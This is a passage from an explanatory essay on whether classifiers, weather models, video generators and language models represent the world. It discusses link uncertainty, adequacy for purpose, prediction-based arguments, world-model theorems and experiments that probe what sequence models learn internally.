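To test whether such patterns exist, the team took small photographs in ten classes, altered each one imperceptibly until an ordinary network put it in a different class, and gave it that class as its new label. To a person, the altered photographs look like dogs labelled "cat", ships labelled "frog" and so on. The team trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every class received one fixed wrong label. All dogs might be labelled "cat", for example, so anything the network learned from visible features would mislead it in the test. It still got 43.7% right. The invisible patterns must therefore carry information about what is in ordinary photographs.

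Philosophers and computer scientists have not settled what this means. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether people would use these features to categorise things if they could see them. The explanation also does not fit every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged exceptions in a footnote, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a class of "adversarial bugs" that use no such feature and come from blind spots in a particular network's weights.

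Whether a classifier's answer is a mistake can depend on its declared job. A network with a blind spot has failed even at the task it was trained on. The snow classifier, however, had learned a rule that fitted all 20 of its training photographs. Its answer for a husky in the snow is wrong only because its declared job was to recognise animals. If its job had been to detect snow, the same answer would have been correct.

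### Weather models

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and starts from an estimate of the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each. It then applies the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate the values a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. Errors are clearly defined, because forecasters can compare Monday's forecast for Thursday with what their instruments record on Thursday. Small errors in the starting estimate grow from step to step, and the model needs separate, approximate formulas for clouds smaller than a box.

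Since about 2022, researchers have also built weather models that learn from records and contain no equations of motion. GraphCast, which Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts its state six hours from now. To forecast ten days ahead, it runs 40 times, adding each prediction to the input for the next run, much as a language model does with each token it generates.

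GraphCast and a language model both predict the next item in a sequence. The important difference is that GraphCast's next item is a state of the atmosphere, while a language model's is a piece of text that somebody wrote, perhaps about the atmosphere. During training, GraphCast's loss measures the squared difference between its prediction and a reconstruction of past weather. The reconstruction blends observations with the output of a physical model, so it differs somewhat from the actual weather, but it contains no fiction or jokes, as a language model's training text does.

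GraphCast, a learned weather model, beat the leading physical model on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that physical model, put its own learned model into daily operation in February 2025. The centre reported gains of up to 20% over physical models on some measures, and it runs both kinds of model side by side.

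The typical errors of learned weather models partly reflect the loss they are trained to minimise. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town with winds of 40 metres per second or to miss it and leave the air still. A forecast of 40 is off by 40 half the time, so its average squared error is 800. A forecast of 20 is always off by 20, so its average squared error is 400. Training to minimise squared error therefore favours a moderate wind that nobody expects. Newer learned models avoid much of this blurring by producing many alternative forecasts.

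A learned weather model might represent the atmosphere even if nobody put any physics into it. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, note that scientific models often represent quantities and the relations among them without representing causes or mechanisms, and that a model can predict accurately while being badly wrong about structure. The best Earth-centred models of astronomy gave the positions of the planets to several significant figures, but Kepler's Sun-centred model also implies that Venus must show a full set of phases like the Moon's. Models that agree about all the recorded data can therefore still disagree about something nobody has yet observed.

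Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a similar test on hurricanes in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They removed the strongest storms, Categories 3 to 5, from the training records of FourCastNet, a learned weather model. The retrained model could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately and predicted weaker ones instead. This is a failure under distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system has learned from and those it meets in use. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some of its skill there, apparently because it had learned something general about strong storms from the other basins. The equations of motion in a physical model apply to a Category 5 storm even without records of earlier ones, although past observations help set the model's approximate formulas for clouds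 and rain.

### Video generators

In 2024, OpenAI introduced its video generator Sora in a report titled *Video generation models as world simulators*. Programs like Sora learn from many videos, usually by removing random noise that the training program has added to clips. The loss compares their output with footage. Much of that footage shows real events, but some shows cartoons, special effects and slow motion, so a generator that continues such footage well should sometimes show a character running off a cliff and hanging in the air.

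A video generator can show a glass falling slowly without error when it is used to make films, since a director may well want that, but the slow fall is an error when an engineer uses the same generator to predict what will happen when a robot lets go of a glass. The phrase "world simulator" suggests that generators should be judged by the engineer's standard, and researchers have tested them against it.

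*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (Kang et al., 2024) trained video models on simple simulated scenes, such as balls moving at constant speed or colliding. The models were almost perfect on new scenes within the range of the training data. They failed outside that range, and larger models with more data did little better. They seemed to imitate the most similar training scene, and gave more weight to colour than to shape. For example, after training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a blue ball turned it into a blue square.

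In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed and colleagues tested commercial and research video generators on real footage. They filmed 66 events, such as objects falling or colliding, twice each. The generators had to continue each video from its opening, and a score of 100 meant that the continuations matched the real footage as closely as the two takes matched each other. None of the eight models reached 30. Sora scored about 10, although its clips were the hardest to tell from real ones, so someone who judged it by eye would have overestimated how well it simulated physics. Later in 2025, the developers of another model, Magi-1, reported a score of 56.

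### Link uncertainty

The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to its target. Without that evidence, a model's output may look right, but we can't say whether it tells us about the world.

Her first example is a model that the economist Thomas Schelling ran with coins on a checkerboard. Two kinds of coin stand for two groups of people. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and the moves continue until no coin is in that position. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin stays put when as few as 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The model shows how segregation *could* arise from mild preferences, but not that any real city became segregated this way. Studying the rules more closely would not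 settle that question, because they are already completely clear. Answering it required evidence about why real people move, and researchers collected some of that only years later.

Sullivan argues that the same holds for neural networks, whose inner workings are anything but clear. She compares three that are about equally opaque:

- A network classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or healthy. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is low, at least for patients with white skin, who supplied most of the training images.
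- A network called Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test says little about who is ill. That suggests that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, and link uncertainty is higher.
- A network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs each of a gay and a straight man, it could tell which was which 91% of the time. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with such hormones. Link uncertainty is vast.

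The third network is the most instructive because its predictions are good. But they carry information about how people describe themselves on dating sites, and the researchers wanted to draw conclusions about biology.

Medical research links melanoma to the appearance of moles, but if nobody knows what the melanoma network responds to, Sullivan can't be sure that the research applies to it. A dermatologist might lay a ruler beside a mole that worries her, and the network could learn to look for rulers. Sullivan does require some knowledge of what a network relies on, and recommends methods that highlight the important parts of an image. She thinks this rough knowledge is enough, even if the details stay hidden. That seems right for snow and rulers, which people recognise when they see them highlighted, but less convincing for the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found.

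In a later paper, *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan treats machine-learning models in science as highly idealised "toy" models, like Schelling's, that can succeed without resembling their targets. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, does not accept this comparison and instead treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which capture regularities in what we observe without giving the mechanism behind them.

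### Adequacy for purpose

Sullivan asks what would justify using a model to understand something. People often want less than understanding. A harbour master, for example, may only need to know whether to close the gates tonight. Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that we should judge models by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose, not by how accurately and completely they represent their targets.

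Under one of her definitions, a model is adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if using it that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. A type of use includes the users, their method and the circumstances. Her example is a model meant to predict whether an approaching hurricane will raise the sea above a dangerous level at certain places on the American coast within 48 hours. The users are trained forecasters who follow a set procedure, have electricity for their computers, and work in a climate like today's. If any of this changes, the model may stop being adequate even though nobody has altered it.

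A model's adequacy doesn't depend only on its accuracy. A model with large errors may be adequate because the errors cancel out, or because forecasters know about a bias and correct for it afterwards. A very accurate model may be inadequate because its equations are too complicated for anyone to learn from. Parker considers the objection that this blames the model for its users' limitations. She replies that calling a model inadequate means only that it won't serve its purpose in that setting, and that the best remedy may be to change the setting.

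Evidence that a model is adequate for its purpose is easiest to get when the model can be tested directly on that purpose. Engineers can compare a large sample of predictions of a wind farm's output with the power the turbines produced. But they want to know whether a model of drifting radioactive material works before a nuclear reactor has an accident. They can test it on other materials in other places, but success over flat ground is weak evidence about a reactor among hills. The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that we may never know whether a model is adequate for long-term climate prediction. Parker answers that we can then ask whether it is adequate for something easier, such as showing which changes are possible. That is sensible, but it gives up the original purpose, which may have been the one people cared about.

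Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose can be a poor test of processed scientific data when the people who produce the data are separate from those who use them. She gives an example from research on microbes. A company that releases a chatbot is in a similar position to the data producers, because it can't know most of the purposes for which people will use the chatbot.

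Parker's approach helps to show that a designed purpose can determine what counts as an error without making errors rare. Calling a husky a wolf is a mistake because the classifier's makers wanted it to recognise wolves, but how often it makes such mistakes depends on the training data, the loss and the conditions of use. Adequacy also doesn't require a designer, since tree rings can be adequate for estimating past rainfall although nobody made them for that.

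### Where language models fit

| System | What it was built to represent | What its output is compared with in design or training | What counts as an error | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine formula | The sine function | The sine function, by mathematical proof | A value too far from the sine | Large angles |
| Image classifier | Things in photographs | Labels that people attached | The wrong name for the thing | Reliance on backgrounds or other cues that predict the label |
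| Physical weather model | The atmosphere | Physical laws and observations | A mismatch with the weather that occurs | Growth of errors in the starting estimate |
| Learned weather model | The atmosphere | A reconstruction of past weather | A mismatch with the weather that occurs | Blurred forecasts; storms stronger than any in the records |
| Video generator | Disputed: footage, or physical events | Recorded video | Unconvincing footage or impossible events, depending on the purpose | Realistic clips of impossible events |
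| Language model | Disputed: text, or what the text is about | The next token in pretraining; ratings and checkable answers in fine-tuning | A mismatch with the text, the facts or a grader's judgement, depending on its function | Plausible but false statements |

Language models are most like video generators, because both learn from records that people made for many reasons, only sometimes to show how things are. Ruyant thinks that a language model represents a class of "appropriate" texts defined by its makers, rather than the world or the structure of language. The makers define this class partly by choosing the data, for example by filtering out pages that differ too much from trusted sources such as Wikipedia, and partly by fine-tuning. Ladyman and Nefdt, by contrast, consider language models to be good scientific models of certain aspects of human language. On either view, a false sentence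 about the Eiffel Tower is not automatically an error in the way that a false rain forecast is, because it could be the sort of sentence that people write.

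## Does predicting text well require modelling what the text is about?

Pretraining compares a language model's output only with text, but modelling the world might be the best way to predict what people write about it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, took this view in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. He accepted that this is statistics, but thought that compressing the statistics of human writing requires knowing what in the world produces them. People write as they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so he expected a good enough predictor to deduce those too.

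### The argument from optimal prediction

The argument has three premises. Text has causes, including its writers and often the events they describe. Knowing about these causes helps predict what comes next. The best possible predictor uses everything in the earlier text that helps. It seems to follow that this predictor models the causes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, developed the argument a month later in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. His main point was that training on human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list of numbers and their prime factors, with entries like "8633, 89, 97". The person who made the list could start with the primes and multiply them. A predictor gets 8633 first, so it has to factor the number to give 89 a high probability.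 Similarly, a person can misspell a word without having a theory of their mistakes, but predicting the exact misspelling could require a very good one.

The list of primes also shows a weakness in the argument. Factoring would lower the loss, but Yudkowsky says that a GPT model obviously won't succeed at it when the primes are large, and nobody expects training to produce a network that can. One commenter objected that we can infer little from the minimum of a loss function about the loss that any particular system can reach. Another replied that Yudkowsky needed only the weaker claim that training keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. That seems right as a defence of Yudkowsky, but the claim that language models model reality depends on what training actually produces. In a second interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (Patel, 2025), Sutskever said that current models "generalize dramatically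 worse than people". He wasn't withdrawing the earlier argument, but his remark suggests that real models are some way from the predictor that the argument describes.

The first premise also needs qualifying. Williams points out that people often write about things that are absent, past, possible, false or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is near the writer. False and fictional texts still have causes, but their subject matter may not be among them. Knowing the conventions of astrology would help a network predict a horoscope column, but knowing the readers' actual futures would not, because those futures had no influence on the column.

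### What text cannot settle

Even a perfect predictor only has to distinguish between states of the world that make a difference to the text. Imagine a town, A, where it rains on 30% of days, independently from one day to the next. The local newspaper prints one word a day, "rain" or "dry". It reports rain on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones, so the share of days on which it reports rain is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

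In town B, it rains on 34% of days and the newspaper is always right. The best predictor for either newspaper gives "rain" a probability of 0.34 every day. The two archives are statistically identical, so no amount of reading or computing power could reveal which town an archive came from. But 34% is the true frequency of rain only in town B.

A second newspaper can help. If it is as reliable as the first and makes its errors independently, the share of days on which both newspapers in A report rain is

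0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25

In B, both newspapers still report rain on 34% of days. The predictions now differ as well. When the first newspaper reports rain, the second does the same 74% of the time in A and always in B. But if the second newspaper in A copies the first, both report rain on 34% of days and the towns are indistinguishable again, so more text does not always provide more evidence about the world.

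Two independent newspapers rule out B, but they don't establish how often it rains in A. A town C would produce the same figures of 34% and 25% if it rained there on 46% of days and each newspaper missed 26% of the wet days but never reported rain on a dry one. A third independent newspaper would distinguish A from C, since all three would report rain on 21.9% of days in A and 18.4% in C.

In a town D, it rains on 70% of days, and each newspaper prints "rain" on 10% of wet days and 90% of dry ones. This is town A with wet and dry weather swapped, so someone who reads only the newspapers couldn't tell the two towns apart, however many newspapers there were. It might be more natural to say that "rain" means dry weather in D, and that D's newspapers are right 90% of the time.

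Real text is much richer than this. It includes diaries, flood records and complaints about wet shoes, many written independently, and an exchange like the one in D would have to be made consistently in all of them. But a great deal of text is copied, as when hundreds of websites reprint the same news agency report.

### Different mechanisms, same predictions

Suppose A has ten newspapers with independent errors, some more careless than others. A predictor could store the probability of each of the 1,024 possible combinations of ten reports. Or it could store how often it rains and two error rates for each newspaper, which is only 21 numbers, and calculate those probabilities from them. The two methods would make the same predictions and so have the same loss. But only the second has an internal quantity that represents the chance of rain, which it raises or lowers as it reads each report.

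Sutskever's remark about compression is strongest here. A network has a limited number of weights and sees a limited amount of text, so it may do better with 21 numbers than with 1,024, and the difference grows with each added newspaper. This is a good reason to expect networks to model some hidden causes, but it doesn't prove that any given network does, because a simpler method may also exist that predicts slightly worse and never represents the rain.

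Researchers have tried to prove that a system that performs well enough must contain a model of something. The main theorems differ in their assumptions and their definitions of a model, and most are not about predicting text.

### The good regulator theorem

The best known comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator is anything that responds to a system so as to keep outcomes steady, as a heating controller does with the temperature of a room. The system is in some state *S*, the regulator takes an action *R*, and together they determine an outcome *Z*. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if the entropy of *Z*, a measure of how much the outcome varies, is as low as possible. (By this standard a controller that always keeps the room at a steady five degrees is a success.)

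In any given state of the system, all the actions an optimal regulator might take lead to the same outcome. If they led to different outcomes, shifting probability towards whichever was more common overall would reduce the entropy, so the regulator wouldn't be optimal. Choosing among these actions at random is a needless complication, so the simplest optimal regulator takes just one action in each state. Its action is therefore a function of the system's state, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by calling it a model.

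They acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, but said these are more complicated than necessary. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raises more serious objections in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. A regulator that just copied the system's state would count as a model of it. So would one that did the same thing in every state, if this kept the outcome steady, because a constant action is still a function of the state. The regulator in the proof also responds directly to the system's state, so it doesn't have to work out the state from incomplete evidence, which is the main difficulty for someone learning about the world from newspapers.

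Wentworth then gives four conditions under which a regulator really must store a model:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions given its evidence.
- Evidence arrives in at least two stages, and it has to keep something from the first stage until the second.
- It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- What arrives at the second stage can set many different problems, enough that any difference in what the first-stage evidence implies about the system would matter to at least one of them.

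Under these conditions, the regulator must store two pieces of early evidence differently if they support different conclusions about the system, because a later problem might depend on the difference. If they support the same conclusions, it must store them identically, because keeping them distinct would waste storage. The stored information is therefore equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's possible states, which is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model.

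During pretraining, a language model doesn't regulate anything, since its predictions don't affect the passage. Wentworth's version can still apply if each prediction counts as a decision. Text meets his last condition fairly well. For example, the final chapter of a detective story can depend on almost any detail in the first. The other conditions fit less well. Real models are not optimal. The transformer, the design behind most language models, also keeps internal states for all the earlier tokens in its window and can consult them again, so it has less need to compress what it has read into a minimal summary.

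*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever an agent succeeds at regulating something, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its inputs. The theorem holds for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and the beliefs are sets of possibilities rather than probabilities. It applies very widely, but the beliefs may be trivial, and a different observer might attribute different ones to the same system. For example, a heater left permanently on low may keep a cellar within the right temperature range. An observer can interpret the heater as believing that the cellar is in that range, but this belief never changes. If language models had models of the world only in this sense, the claim that they model the world would be true but of little interest.

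### Beliefs about a hidden state

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, rely on a theory of prediction itself. They assume that the data comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. One of their examples repeats three steps, emitting a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or a 1 chosen by a coin toss. A typical stretch is 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1.

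Someone who knows the rule but joins partway through still has to work out where in the cycle the process is. The best way to do this is to hold a probability for each hidden state and update it after every token:

new belief = η*T* / (sum of the entries of η*T*)

Here η is the old belief, written as a list of probabilities. *T* is a table for the token that has just appeared. It gives the probability that the process, starting from each hidden state, emits that token and moves to each possible next state. Before any tokens appear, the three steps are equally likely. If the first two tokens are 0 and 1, the observer knows that the coin toss comes next. If they are 1 and 0, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

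In both cases the best prediction for the next token is 50% for 0 and 50% for 1, but the observer's beliefs differ, which affects the prediction one step later. The token after next is certain to be 0 if the history is 0 then 1, but has only a 25% chance of being 0 if the history is 1 then 0. A predictor that merged the two histories would predict the next token just as well but the one after it less well. Training on next tokens can therefore favour a system that keeps information about the more distant future, even though the loss doesn't directly reward it.

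A recurrent network passes a single internal state from each token to the next. It is a theorem that if the network predicts as well as possible, this state must contain everything in the past that is relevant to predicting the entire future. Shai and colleagues say the implication is much less obvious for transformers. They hypothesize that a transformer must hold this information somewhere across its layers at each token, and they tested this on small networks.

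One test used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each possible belief about the hidden state can be plotted as a point in a triangle with a corner for each state, and the beliefs of a perfect predictor form a fractal. Researchers trained a transformer only to predict the tokens, then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional internal activity to the triangle. The fractal appeared in the mapped activity, emerging gradually during training. It collapsed when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, so it was not just an artifact of the fitting.

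A second process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token, so a network that represented only next-token predictions would not distinguish them. The distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), and matched the differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² of 0.31).

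These systems were tiny, with three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. For natural language, a full list of probabilities would not fit into a model's internal activity, so a language model could at best hold a compressed version. The researchers also did not test whether the network used the beliefs to make its predictions. They mention that Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs in this linear form. Perfect prediction on that task therefore does not require the linear form that training produced.

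This result comes closest of these to covering a text predictor. But the hidden states belong to a process that could have generated the text, and they need not be states of the world. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data, and Shai and colleagues expect a network to represent beliefs about the states of the smallest one. For the single newspaper in town A, the smallest model has only one state, a biased coin that comes up "rain" 34% of the time. A network could represent its belief about that process perfectly without representing the weather.

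### Agents with goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents. It defines a world model as an approximation to the probability that each action, taken in each state, leads to each other state. Unlike a description of the current state alone, such a model allows the agent to plan. The paper assumes an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, with fixed rules and a current state the agent can always see. It also assumes that the agent can accept many goals, each a sequence of up to *n* steps or a choice between such sequences, and that its chance of achieving any of them is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

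The theorem is that the agent's choices alone then determine an estimate of every transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.75 when *n* is 2, which is too large to be useful. It falls to about 0.075 when *n* is 101, and to 0.024 when *n* is 1,001. So even a fairly unreliable agent must have accurate information about its environment if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare transitions are an exception, because the error can be large compared with the probability.

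The proof works by offering the agent a choice between incompatible goals. For example, we might ask a robot to push a sticky door 100 times and either open it more than *k* times or open it at most *k* times, using its first action to signal which goal it has chosen. If *k* is small, a competent robot chooses the first goal. If it switches to the second when *k* reaches about 70, we can infer from its choices alone that the door opens on roughly 70% of pushes.

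The theorem establishes that the information is in the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues describe learning such a policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. The theorem holds regardless of what is inside the agent, so it would also hold for an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history. Such a table would contain the transition probabilities only in the sense that someone could work them out from it. This is more than correlation, since the agent's success depends on its choices fitting the probabilities, but it doesn't show that any internal component stands for the door.

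A second theorem in the same work deals with agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent is optimal, we can't learn anything useful about the size of the transition probabilities from its choices. An agent that picks the better of two buttons behaves the same whether they work 90% and 10% of the time or 51% and 50%. Neither theorem applies to a language model in pretraining, because it has no goals and takes no actions. The second theorem therefore doesn't show that next-token predictors need no world model, even though they too deal with one step at a time. A language model also outputs probabilities, which contain much more information than a choice between buttons.

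The main theorem is more relevant to a language model fine-tuned to carry out long tasks, such as fixing a program and running the tests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment, which is all any agent can see of a large computer system. A coding agent that reliably achieved a wide range of long goals would need something like a world model of the computer it works on. This would follow from what the agent can do, and pretraining on next tokens would be only part of how it learned to do it.

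### Language models and world models

Some researchers argued in 2026 that language models are already a special case of world models, in which the state of the world is the text so far and the only possible action is to add a token. On this view, next-token prediction lies at one end of a range of methods. Others in the range predict several tokens at once, a summary of the text to come, or the next internal state. Systems at the far end predict an abstract description of what will happen next and leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf in a video. Moving along the range removes restrictions but loses two practical advantages of language models. Text is abundant on the internet, while records of physical actions and their results are scarce, and the transformer is well suited to discrete tokens.

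Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, is the leading advocate of giving up token-by-token prediction. In 2022, he argued that general intelligence would require systems like his joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead. He still says publicly that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. If the world being modelled consists of strings of tokens, a language model is trivially a model of it, as Shanahan said when he described these systems as models of the distribution of tokens. This leaves open whether they also model things the text describes, such as rain. LeCun's claim is about what human-level intelligence requires, and a language model could fall well short of that and still model some of the things people write about. The disagreement is harder to sort out because, as *An Introduction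 to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes, the meaning of "world model" is "surprisingly ambiguous". People use the term for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together.

### The octopus

None of the theorems explains what would make a text predictor's internal state about rain rather than about the word "rain". Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised this problem in 2020 with a thought experiment, which Williams retells. Two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and, over time, learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Its replies look sensible, but it has never seen a coconut and has no way to connect the signal "coconut"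 with the fruit. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't understand the messages, and that a system trained only on text is in the same position.

The philosopher Stevan Harnad made a similar point in 1990, as Coelho Mollo and Millière describe. He asked whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up each string of unfamiliar shapes would lead only to more unfamiliar shapes.

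One reply is that people also learn about many things only from words. Most people who know that uranium is radioactive have never knowingly seen any. They read or heard about it from others who had mostly done the same, in a chain that goes back to chemists with samples. If an ordinary reader can use the word "uranium" to refer to uranium, then learning only from words can't by itself prevent a system from referring to things.

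The reply shows that we don't need direct contact with everything we refer to, but not that we could refer to things without contact with anything. Someone who reads that uranium is a heavy, silvery metal has probably lifted heavy things and seen metals, while the octopus has no such experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless think that text alone can be enough. They distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding", including links to the senses and links to other words, and argue that the relevant one is referential grounding, which means having the right causal history with the thing referred to. On their view, having a body or being trained on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

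Williams mentions the proposal that a model's states might be linked to coconuts indirectly, through the word "coconut". He considers it a significant hurdle that people so often use words when the things they refer to are absent. This is a problem if the link requires a coconut near the speaker. But facts about a thing can also influence text written far away from it. For example, the Eiffel Tower's location affects what guidebooks say even when their authors write them in Leeds.

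Another reply is that text preserves relations among the things it describes. If the castaways write about their days in enough detail, the octopus could learn that coconuts come from palms, that storms bring them down, and that opening one takes a rock. Williams reports that Anders Søgaard uses such correspondences to answer Bender and Koller. A structure of thousands of relations is unlikely to match anything by chance, but it can sometimes fit the world in two ways, as in town D, and then the relations alone don't determine which is correct.

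The octopus thought experiment does not refute the argument from optimal prediction. To predict B's messages as well as possible, the octopus would have to track anything on the island that affects them and that earlier messages give evidence about. If B complains whenever food runs low, this might include a running count of the coconuts B has left. Bender and Koller could accept this and still say that the octopus doesn't know what it is counting.

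## What have experiments found that sequence models learn about the worlds behind their data?

Researchers can record every number that a neural network computes, and they can check whether its outputs fit together as they would if it had an accurate model of the world behind its data. Both kinds of experiment are easiest to interpret when the researchers know exactly what produced the data, so many use small networks trained on board games, street maps or simulated planets.

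### Probes and interventions

At each token, every layer of a network computes a long list of numbers, which I'll call its internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from that activity. Researchers run the network on inputs for which they know the property, train the probe to predict it from the activity alone, and then test the probe on new inputs. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Most probes are linear, meaning they only take weighted sums of the activity, so they can do little computation of their own.

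An intervention changes a network's internal activity while the network is running. If researchers alter the part that a probe reads and the output changes to match, that is evidence that the network was using that part.

Kenneth Li and colleagues used both methods on Othello-GPT, a transformer they trained to predict the next move in Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a disc changes owner when the opponent traps it. The training transcripts list only the square of each move, so the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its top predictions were nearly always legal, and probes could recover what was on each square from its internal activity. When the team altered that activity to encode a different board, the predicted moves changed to suit that board.

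Linear probes had done badly in this first study, and the team needed a more complicated kind. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the linear probes did badly because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. A linear probe worked well when it was trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, which is a sensible way to encode the board because the rules are the same for both players. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, treat this sensitivity to how the board is described as a weakness of probes. The two descriptions are equivalent, yet a researcher who tried only the first might have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board.

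### Colours, places and dates

Researchers have also probed language models trained on ordinary text. Williams describes a 2021 study in which Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave three models prompts containing colour words. These models had learned by filling in gaps or spotting replaced words, not by predicting the next token. The team compared the models' internal activity with CIELAB, a system of coordinates in which colours that look alike are close together. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activity, although the models had never received an image. The match was modest but statistically significant.

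Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran a similar experiment on places and dates, using the language models Llama-2 and Pythia. Linear probes could estimate where a landmark is and when an event happened from the models' internal activity. Along certain directions in that activity, the internal states for events were also in chronological order.

These are structural correspondences, but they are open to Williams's objection that a different correspondence may explain the system's success. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in different contexts, and may use words for similar colours in similar contexts. A language model could be relying only on these patterns of word use.

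### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. If the activity at each point contains more numbers than there are examples, a linear probe can fit any answers, even on a network with random weights. Researchers guard against this by testing on new examples and running the same probe on an untrained network.

Even when a probe detects information that is really in the network, the network's later layers may not use it.

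Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out conditions that would together be enough for representation. An internal state must carry information that the system can exploit, and it must help produce robust behaviour related to the feature it represents. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink for someone who uses it only to find their way, because nothing they do with the map is related to the ink.

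A probe tests only whether the information is present. Testing the other conditions requires intervening on the state, and the output should then change in a way that fits what the state supposedly represents. Damaging a random part of the network would also change its output, but would not show what that part represented.

### The capital-cities experiment

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, used interventions to study how language models recall capital cities. Their detailed experiments were on GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They gave it the capital of France as an example and asked for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they converted the model's activity into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In the middle layers, the top token was "Poland". At layer 19, the model added a vector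 (a list of numbers) to its activity, and the top token became "Warsaw".

The team then added that vector across several layers of the network while it processed the meaningless sequence "table mug free China", repeated several times. Normally the network would continue the pattern with "China". With the vector added, its top prediction became "Beijing", although nothing in the text mentioned capitals. The vector's effect was therefore more general than completing one sentence about Poland.

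The vector did not work for every country. On average, it raised the right capital from about tenth place to third in the list of likely tokens, and it put the right capital first in 21.3% of cases. It had no real effect in about 37% of cases, compared with about 20% for the capitals of American states. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the network had learned only weak associations for countries that its training text seldom mentioned. In one error, the network gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia.

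The team found the mechanism for relations that pair each item with exactly one other, such as a country and its capital, but not for relations that allow several answers. When the answer was already in the prompt, the network used a different mechanism to copy it.

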